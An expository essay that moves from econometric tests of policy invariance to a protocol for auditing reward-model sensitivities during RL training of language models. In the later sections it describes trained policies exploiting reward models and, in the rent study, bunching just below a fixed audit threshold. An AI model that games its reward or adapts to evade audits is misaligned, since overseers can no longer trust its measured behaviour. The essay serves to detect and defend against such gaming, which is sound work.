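Central banks need forecasts, and many of their decisions are small departures from what they usually do. In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) ask when estimates from the current policy regime are good enough for such decisions. In their model, the central bank switches at random between low and high money growth, and people infer the regime from its actions. An intervention has a direct effect, which a linear model of the current regime predicts correctly. If people begin to think the regime has changed, the intervention also has an expectations-formation effect, which the linear model omits.

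To judge how likely that is, Leeper and Zha compare the direct effect with its normal variation. Let $C_s$ be the effect of a policy surprise after $s$ months, and let $\tilde\varepsilon_1, \dots, \tilde\varepsilon_K$ be the surprises that the bank is considering, in standard deviations. The statistic is

$$\frac{\sum_{s=0}^{K-1} C_s\,\tilde\varepsilon_{K-s}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s=0}^{K-1} C_s^2}},$$

and the intervention is modest if its absolute value is well below 2. Suppose every $C_s$ is 1 and the horizon is 12 months. A single surprise of 2 standard deviations gives $2/\sqrt{12} = 0.6$, while a surprise of only 0.7 in each month gives 2.4. Leeper and Zha likewise found that a small but persistent intervention is more likely to upset a linear model than a large but brief one.

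Many interventions that Federal Reserve officials routinely consider were modest by this standard, yet large enough to change forecasts in ways that mattered. A value above 2 doesn't prove that the old estimates will fail, because the two regimes may be so similar that a change in beliefs has little effect. A low value supports using the old estimates for a temporary departure from the current rule, but not for a permanent switch to a new rule.

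### Reconstructing a new rule from past surprises

McKay and Wolf (2023) showed how to predict the effects of a new policy rule without specifying a full structural model. Their method requires an invariance assumption, that policy affects private behavior only through the expected path of the policy instrument (as described in Wang, 2026, *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*). If people expect interest rates of 3% this year and 4% next year, they must behave the same way whether those rates come from a new rule or from departures from the old one. Economists can then combine the estimated effects of past surprises and announcements so that the expected path matches the new rule.

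For example, suppose an oil shock raises inflation by 2 points under the current rule, and the central bank responds by raising interest rates by 1 point this year and 0.5 points next year. Economists estimate from past episodes that a surprise 1-point increase this year lowers inflation by 0.4 points, and that announcing a 1-point increase for next year lowers it by 0.6 points. Under a rule that kept rates unchanged after oil shocks, inflation would rise by $2 + 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 2.7$ points.

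The method needs estimates for several different kinds of policy shock, and economists rarely have many. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) had three for an eight-quarter path of the US interest rate. An economist with only one kind of shock can assume that the central bank surprises people anew each quarter. But in this application the surprises had to be large for several quarters in a row, and people would presumably start to expect them.

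The invariance assumption also rules out Lucas's Phillips curve example, in which a rule that made inflation more erratic would change sellers' behavior even if the expected path of policy stayed the same.

### Predicting a group left out of the estimation

Randomized programs allow a more direct check, in which economists set aside the data from the new regime and try to predict them. Mexico's Progresa program paid poor rural families if their children attended school, and ran a randomized experiment from 1997 to 1999. Todd and Wolpin (2006) fitted a model of parents' decisions about schooling and childbearing without data on the treated families after payments began, then used the model to predict how those families would respond.

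The estimation data contained no payments, but the wages that children could earn varied. A child who attends school gives up those wages, so a payment for attendance works much like a lower wage. The forecast relies on families treating the two alike, just as the sales-tax forecast relied on buyers treating a tax like a higher price.

*Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (Chen, 2018) reports that the predicted attendance rate was within two percentage points of the actual rate for most of eight groups of children. The error was about eight points for boys and girls aged 13 or over who had finished primary school but were behind for their age.

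Chen also predicted attendance with five machine-learning algorithms that don't model how families make decisions. All five had smaller average errors than the structural model, so Chen concludes that the program did little to undermine such predictions. The structural model did better in long-run simulations, where its errors were within 10 points and those of some of the algorithms were as much as 30.

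However, attendance rates are fairly easy to predict. Most younger children go to primary school anyway, so an accurate forecast for them reveals little about the effect of paying their parents. Predicting the difference in attendance between treated and untreated families is a harder test of invariance.

### Relations that hold across environments

The methods so far start from a relation an economist already has in mind. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, instead start from a list of possible predictors and data from several environments, such as regions or periods under different policies. Their method tests whether each subset of the predictors has the same relation to the outcome in all environments, then returns the predictors that appear in every subset that passes.

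Suppose wages $Y$ equal training $X$ plus noise, and spending $Z$ equals wages plus noise. Both noise terms have variance 1. The variance of training is 1 in one region and 4 in another.

| Predictors of wages | Region 1 | Region 2 | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance 2 | variance 5 | No |
| Training | slope 1 | slope 1 | Yes |
| Spending | slope 0.67 | slope 0.83 | No |
| Training and spending | slopes 0.5 and 0.5 | slopes 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |

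Two subsets pass, and training is the only predictor in both, so the method returns training. If each test has a 5% error rate, the true set of direct causes passes with at least 95% probability, and whenever it passes, the method can't return anything outside that set. When the tests have low power, more subsets pass and fewer predictors appear in all of them, so the result is less informative but not falsely reassuring.

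A relation can pass this test and still not be structural for every future change. The regression on training and spending has the same slopes in both regions only because the noise in spending has the same variance in each. If that variance were 4 in a third region, the slopes there would be 0.8 and 0.2.

The method also returns nothing if the environments are too similar. If the regions differed only in the noise in spending, wages would have the same distribution in both, so the empty subset would pass. The method returns only predictors that appear in every passing subset, so it would return none.

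The guarantee also fails if the environment directly affects the outcome. For example, if one region introduced a wage subsidy, the relation between training and wages could change even though training is the true cause. The method would then usually reject every subset, but a wrong subset might pass by coincidence.

Unmeasured common causes are a problem for the same reason. Suppose an extra unit of training raises wages by one unit in both regions, and each unit of unmeasured ability directly adds one unit to training and one to wages. If ability has variance 1 in both regions, and the other influences on training have variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second, the slope of wages on training is 1.5 in the first and 1.2 in the second. With enough data, the method would reject training as a stable predictor, although its effect on wages is the same in both regions.

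## What evidence an audit should report

An auditor can train a policy against the reward model and measure the same sensitivities on the policy's responses. How much of this work they need to do depends on what they want to claim.

### The claim and its scope

| Claim | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the reward model | A list adds 0.5 points on average | Clean edits to a stated set of responses, repeated on later responses if the claim covers them |
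| Forecast of the policy | Training will make lists more common | Several scored responses per prompt from the starting policy, plus a past run if the forecast includes sizes |
| Certificate that a bias is gone | The correction removed the length bias and did no harm | Policies trained with and without the correction, an independent measure of quality, and a list of other attributes |

A description limited to the audited responses needs no training runs, and for a frozen reward model it never goes out of date. Applying the half point to a trained policy's responses requires a description with a scope, meaning the class of policy changes over which the number should hold. The auditor should name the training method and its KL penalty, the reference policies, the prompts and the largest KL divergence covered. The auditor should also state whether the KL divergence is per token or per response,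 because some training software logs it per token. For a 500-token response, 0.1 nats per token is 50 nats per response.

An audit should also report its sampling settings as part of its scope. In their forecasting study, Wang and colleagues first sampled responses without the chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message ends and the model's answer begins. The sensitivities they measured on those samples were 2.6 to 3.8 times too high, and they discarded those measurements.

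To forecast how behaviors will change, Wang and colleagues recommend applying their covariance predictor to about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, sampled with the same settings as in training. This predicts the direction of each change. Predicting its size also requires one coefficient per behavior, fitted to an earlier edit in the same training setup.

The auditor should write down the claim, the scope and the tolerance before seeing any training results. Wang and colleagues did this for their follow-up experiments. For example, they required the observed increase in headers to be at most 1.5 times the forecast, and one of three reward model upgrades failed this test. They also kept a dated log of every later change to the design. Without such a record, readers can't tell whether the auditor chose the tolerance to fit the result.

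### What to measure

The most useful addition to an average effect is a breakdown by context. For lists, the auditor would report one effect for responses with headings and another for responses without them. The auditor can use these two numbers to predict the average effect on a trained policy's responses and then measure it, much as economists predict outcomes for a group they left out of the estimation. If the prediction fails, the effect also depends on something other than headings. The audit should report the sample size for each context, because training can make a context so rare that few responses remain to measure.

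The auditor should repeat the measurement on best-of-N outputs, after a short training run, and at several later checkpoints, because a short run alone can be misleading. In the rent study, Wang and colleagues used 150-step pilot runs to choose a length penalty that should have kept responses within 4% of the starting policy's average of about 218 tokens. After the full 600 steps, responses averaged 152 tokens.

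Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two reference policies of different lineages, because their impossibility proof varies only the reference policy. They also cite Malik and colleagues (2026), who found that high benchmark scores failed to carry over to reinforcement learning when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages. Sensitivities can also differ between reference policies. In the rent study, for example, the Llama reward model's early scores for invented details did. Even if two policies agree, that is only weak evidence about a third.

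A certificate must also cover attributes that nobody tried to change, and Lamparth and colleagues suggest length, confidence and sycophancy as a minimum. Wang and colleagues tested two common fixes for overoptimization, a length penalty and an ensemble that used the lower of two reward models' scores. With neither fix, the judges preferred the trained policy's responses to the reference policy's 66.6% of the time. This fell to 60.4% with the penalty and 61.4% with the ensemble. An auditor who looked only at length would have called the penalty a success. The ensemble increased the average response length to 728 tokens.

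The judge of quality should use different criteria from the training reward, or it will tend to follow the reward instead of quality. If quality falls after a correction, Lamparth and colleagues recommend training with partial corrections, such as a quarter, half and three quarters of the full one. If any of these improves on the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the attribute probably carried real information about quality.

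Auditors should report the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt, before and after any correction and at each checkpoint. Unless the training method rescales the scores, a wider spread has much the same effect as a higher learning rate. In the forecasting study, the spread under the six edited reward models ranged from 0.97 to 1.56 times the spread under the placebo. After Wang and colleagues equalized the spreads, the three edits with the widest spreads lengthened responses by an average of 68 tokens, down from 134. Part of that drop occurred because responses in the new placebo runs were longer.

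Finally, the auditor has to recheck the labeler or rewriter on each new set of responses. If a rewriter fails to remove a list from 20% of a trained policy's responses, the auditor will measure a true effect of 0.50 as 0.40 and report drift that never happened. Wang and colleagues checked 50 of their judge's labels by hand and found only one borderline error, but that result is compatible with an error rate as high as 9%. The check is also too small to show whether the error rate differs between early and late responses.

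### Why best-of-N is not enough

Best-of-N is an attractive test because it needs no training, but at N = 256 it reaches at most about 4.5 nats, while the rent study's training runs reached at least 112. Reaching 112 nats with best-of-N would take about $10^{49}$ samples per prompt.

Selection also limits how common a rare kind of response can become. The chance that best-of-N returns a given kind of response is at most the chance that at least one of the N samples is of that kind, so

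$$P_{\text{best-of-}N}(A) \le N\,P_{\text{ref}}(A).$$

If the reference policy writes an odd kind of answer once in 100,000 answers, best-of-256 returns it at most 0.26% of the time, so it would barely affect an average over best-of-256 outputs. In the earlier example, the optimal policy wrote such an answer 62% of the time at $\beta = 0.25$.

If a sensitivity drifts under best-of-N within 4.5 nats of KL divergence, the failed test shows that it doesn't hold for every policy change in that range. A passed test supports using the measured sensitivity for best-of-N at the same or smaller N, but not for training, even at the same KL divergence, because training can shift probability toward different responses.

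### Testing for equivalence

The usual significance test checks whether a sensitivity has changed at all. Failing to find a change is weak evidence of stability when the test has little power, as with economists' tests of super exogeneity. An equivalence test can show that any change is too small to matter. Drug regulators use this kind of test to decide whether a generic drug is close enough to the original.

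Suppose the auditor measures an average effect of 0.50 on the reference policy's responses and decides in advance to accept a change of up to 0.10 points in either direction. The auditor then tests two hypotheses, that the effect fell by 0.10 or more and that it rose by 0.10 or more, each at the 5% level. The auditor can reject both exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −0.10 and 0.10. In that case, the sensitivity passes. If the whole interval lies outside that range, the sensitivity has drifted. Otherwise, the result is undetermined.

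In the table, the effect on the trained policy's responses is 0.46, a change of −0.04. Individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.8 points in both samples.

| Responses in each sample | 90% interval for the change | Usual test at the 5% level | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.17 to 0.09 | No significant change | Undetermined |
| 2,000 | −0.08 to 0.00 | No significant change | Passes |
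| 20,000 | −0.05 to −0.03 | Significant change | Passes |

The usual test detects no change with either 200 or 2,000 responses, although the smaller sample can't rule out a fall of 0.17. With 20,000 responses, it detects a change that the auditor had already decided was too small to matter.

By default, Lamparth and colleagues treat a change as zero if it is smaller than about two standard errors, so the tolerance band is ±0.16 with 200 responses and ±0.016 with 20,000. An auditor with noisier data is therefore more likely to conclude that no other attribute shifted. Lamparth and colleagues also offer a band set as a fraction of the original value, which is closer to what an audit needs.

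The right tolerance depends on whether the claim is a description or a forecast. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a sensitivity between 0.40 and 0.60 gives a response with a list a 60% to 65% chance of beating an otherwise equal response without one. Many readers could accept that range in a description. But at $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of 0.10 points multiplies the odds under the optimal policy by 2.7, so the same tolerance could be far too loose for a forecast.

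For an 80% chance of passing, the auditor needs about 1,100 responses in each sample if the true change is zero, and about 3,200 if it is 0.05. These numbers assume that responses are independent and that the claim covers only the policy tested. A claim about a training recipe also has to allow for differences between runs, which more responses from one run can't reveal. Suppose three runs give effects of 0.43, 0.47 and 0.51. If the auditor treats the original 0.50 as exact, the 90% interval for the average change is −0.10 to 0.04, which just passes. With only the first and last of these runs, the interval would be −0.28 to 0.22, which does not pass.

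An audit that certifies ten attributes only if all ten pass can test each one at the usual significance level, but it needs larger samples. If each attribute has an 80% chance of passing and the tests are independent, all ten pass only 11% of the time.

Wang and colleagues come close to this approach in the rent study. Before comparing rare and frequent audits, they decided that an interval within ±3 percentage points would be consistent with the theory that only the expected fine matters. The interval was 1.6 to 6.5 points, so the theory failed that test. They also tested whether reinforcement learning, compared with best-of-N, gives a policy an extra advantage against a reward model from its own family. At 4 nats, the estimated difference in the capture index was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.13, and they reported that they could rule out an effect larger than about 0.13. Readers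 can compare that bound with the largest effect they would tolerate, which they could not do if the study had reported only "no significant effect".

### When an audit expires

An average sensitivity should have an expiry rule, much as a medicine has a date after which nobody vouches for it. A reasonable rule is that the number expires as soon as one of these things happens:

1. The policy moves further from its reference policy, in nats, than the furthest checkpoint at which the sensitivity passed.
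2. The developer changes the reward, including its weights, any added signals or the processing of scores.
3. The developer changes the training method, reference policy, prompts or sampling settings to ones outside the stated scope.

The auditor can update the measured sensitivity by repeating the test on the current policy's responses. If the reward model has changed, they also need to rescore the original responses, because the effect on each response may have changed too.

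The evidence for the KL limit comes mainly from the forecasting study, where the forecasts of rent worked early and then failed. Across the six edits, the late rise in rent correlated with the extra distance the policy had moved, at 0.89 in the first batch of runs and 0.77 in each of two later batches. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the KL divergence and recompute the forecast at a checkpoint.

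KL divergence is only a rough guide, however. In a later test with $\beta = 0.02$, the policy trained to use less formatting ended only 0.008 nats per token further from its starting point than the placebo policy, but its incentive to remove formatting had doubled. Because a sensitivity can drift between two checkpoints while the policy stays within the KL limit, the auditor should state how far apart the checkpoints were.

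The breakdown by context can give an earlier warning. If a list adds 0.8 points without headings and 0.2 with them, the average effect changes by 0.10 when the share of responses with headings changes by 17 percentage points. The developer can monitor that share during training by counting headings, without calling the reward model. A change that large would be a reason to measure again even if the policy were still within its KL limit.

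### A sample report

Suppose an auditor tests an invented reward model called Alder. The auditor makes the descriptive claim that, for each of three attributes, the average effect on the score stays within 0.10 points of its original value. The claim covers GRPO training up to 40 nats per response on a fixed set of general instructions, starting from two reference policies, P and Q, from different model families. The auditor trains three policies from each reference policy and measures each average on 3,000 responses, adding the attribute where it is missing and removing it where it is present. The intervals allow for differences between training runs.

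| Attribute | Reference policy | Original effect | Best-of-256 | 10 nats | 40 nats | 90% interval for change at 40 nats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | P | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.07 to 0.01 | Passes |
| | Q | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.03 to 0.07 | Passes |
| Lists | P | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.29 | −0.44 to −0.34 | Drifts |
| | Q | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.31 | −0.36 to −0.26 | Drifts |
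| Flattery | P | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.27 | −0.08 to 0.22 | Undetermined |
| | Q | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.17 to 0.11 | Undetermined |

Headings also pass under best-of-256 and at 10 nats, so readers can use a figure of about 0.4 points anywhere in the scope the auditor tested.

The average effect of lists is no longer usable after training, and best-of-256 showed almost no sign of this. The average changed because the effect of a list depends on whether the response has headings, and training made headings more common. In the original responses, a list adds 0.8 points without headings and 0.2 with them. Under P, the share of responses with headings rises from 20% to 88%, which predicts an average of 0.27 at 40 nats, compared with the measured 0.29. Under Q, it rises from 30% to 80%, which predicts 0.32, compared with the measured 0.31. Readers should therefore use the two separate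 effects instead of the average. Headings also add 0.6 points less when a response has a list, but their average effect stayed nearly the same because the share of responses with lists changed by only about 5 percentage points.

The auditor can't tell whether sensitivity to flattery drifted. The training runs differed too much from one another, and in a hand check of 200 rewrites, the rewriter failed to change the flattery in 16% of late responses, up from 3% at the start. Reporting "no significant drift" would be true but misleading. The auditor would need a better rewriter and more runs before drawing a conclusion.

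The auditor also reports other changes at 40 nats. Under P, average length rises from 310 to 455 tokens, stated confidence rises from 0.71 to 0.79, and agreement with users' wrong suggestions rises from 22% to 23%. The spread of scores within a prompt falls from 1.4 to 0.9 points. These changes don't affect the result for headings, but they would matter for certifying that Alder has no harmful biases, which this audit doesn't attempt. The results hold only up to 40 nats, and only until Alder's weights or score processing change.

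### Current practice

Lamparth and colleagues found in their survey that published corrections rarely come with this much evidence. The survey covers research papers and benchmarks, so it can't show what laboratories measure internally or what formal audit standards require.

Some benchmarks supply parts of the protocol. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the worse response has the more attractive length or formatting, and its developers compared its scores with the results of training policies against four reward models. RewardBench 2 includes a ties test that depends on the size of score differences as well as their order. Lamparth and colleagues point out that both benchmarks still test reward models on fixed responses, and that RM-Bench's comparison with trained policies was a single check that nobody repeats for each new correction.

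Accuracy on fixed pairs partly predicts the results of training. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models trained on labels with different amounts of noise. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the trained policies' results was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Adding more responses per prompt to the benchmark raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

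*Reward Auditor* (2025) tests how perturbed inputs affect reward models. The change in a reward model's accuracy after a perturbation correlated only weakly with the win rate of the policy trained with that reward model (rank correlation −0.26, p = 0.47). A measure of how the reward model's whole distribution of confidence deteriorates had a strong and significant correlation with the win rate. A p-value of 0.47 at a correlation of −0.26 implies about ten reward models. The 95% interval would then run from roughly −0.8 to 0.4, so the accuracy data are compatible with either a strong relationship or none.

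Two 2026 documents from AI labs contain related evidence. OpenAI's account of the goblin habit includes an audit of the rewards, but only one done after the habit had appeared. Reflection AI's forecasts for Beam follow the forecast protocol much more closely, but a developer can forecast reward gains well without knowing whether any one sensitivity stayed the same.

### Cost, timing and blind spots

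The most obvious objection is the amount of compute required. In the forecasting study, 54 training runs of 200 steps used about 770 GPU-hours, or 14 per run, for a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. At that rate, three 600-step runs from each of two reference policies would take about 260 GPU-hours. Wang and colleagues used less than 100 GPU-hours for all the sampling, scoring and reward model training in their project. Repeated training would take far more compute for a leading chatbot, but its developer has to train it anyway and can save responses from checkpoints. Outside auditors would need access to those responses and to the reward model. With a single run, they could make a claim about that run but not about the training recipe.

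An audit can inform the decision whether to train, because an auditor needs only the starting policy to report a description and a short-term forecast. The auditor can label any claim about later policies as provisional, then confirm or withdraw it using measurements taken during the run. A certificate has to wait until training is over, but the developer can still decide at that point not to release the policy.

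No protocol can test attributes that nobody has listed, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers claim "no substitution within the measured panel" instead of no substitution at all. Auditors can make the list less arbitrary by first searching for differences between responses. Wang and colleagues collected 228 pairs of responses with nearly equal gold reward but very different scores from the reward model in training. A language model described the differences, which they grouped into 25 categories. An auditor could repeat this search on a trained policy's responses, where new behaviors are most likely to appear.

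Auditors can also estimate how much their list leaves out. In the rent study, deletable features and length together accounted for at most about half of the extra rent, even after this search. If auditors published the unexplained share, readers would know that a stable set of sensitivities may cover only a small part of what the policy learned.

Policies can adapt to an audit if its results affect the reward. In the rent study, responses showed signs of bunching just below a fixed audit threshold. Developers should therefore keep this protocol's measurements out of the reward, and auditors should use prompts that the developer hasn't trained on. Even then, developers can unintentionally select for good results. Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints, each with a true drift exactly at the limit of the tolerance, and publishes the audit of one that passes. If the tests are independent,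 the chance of at least one false pass is about 40%, compared with 5% for a single checkpoint chosen in advance. The auditor should publish the results for every checkpoint tested, or retest the chosen one on new responses.
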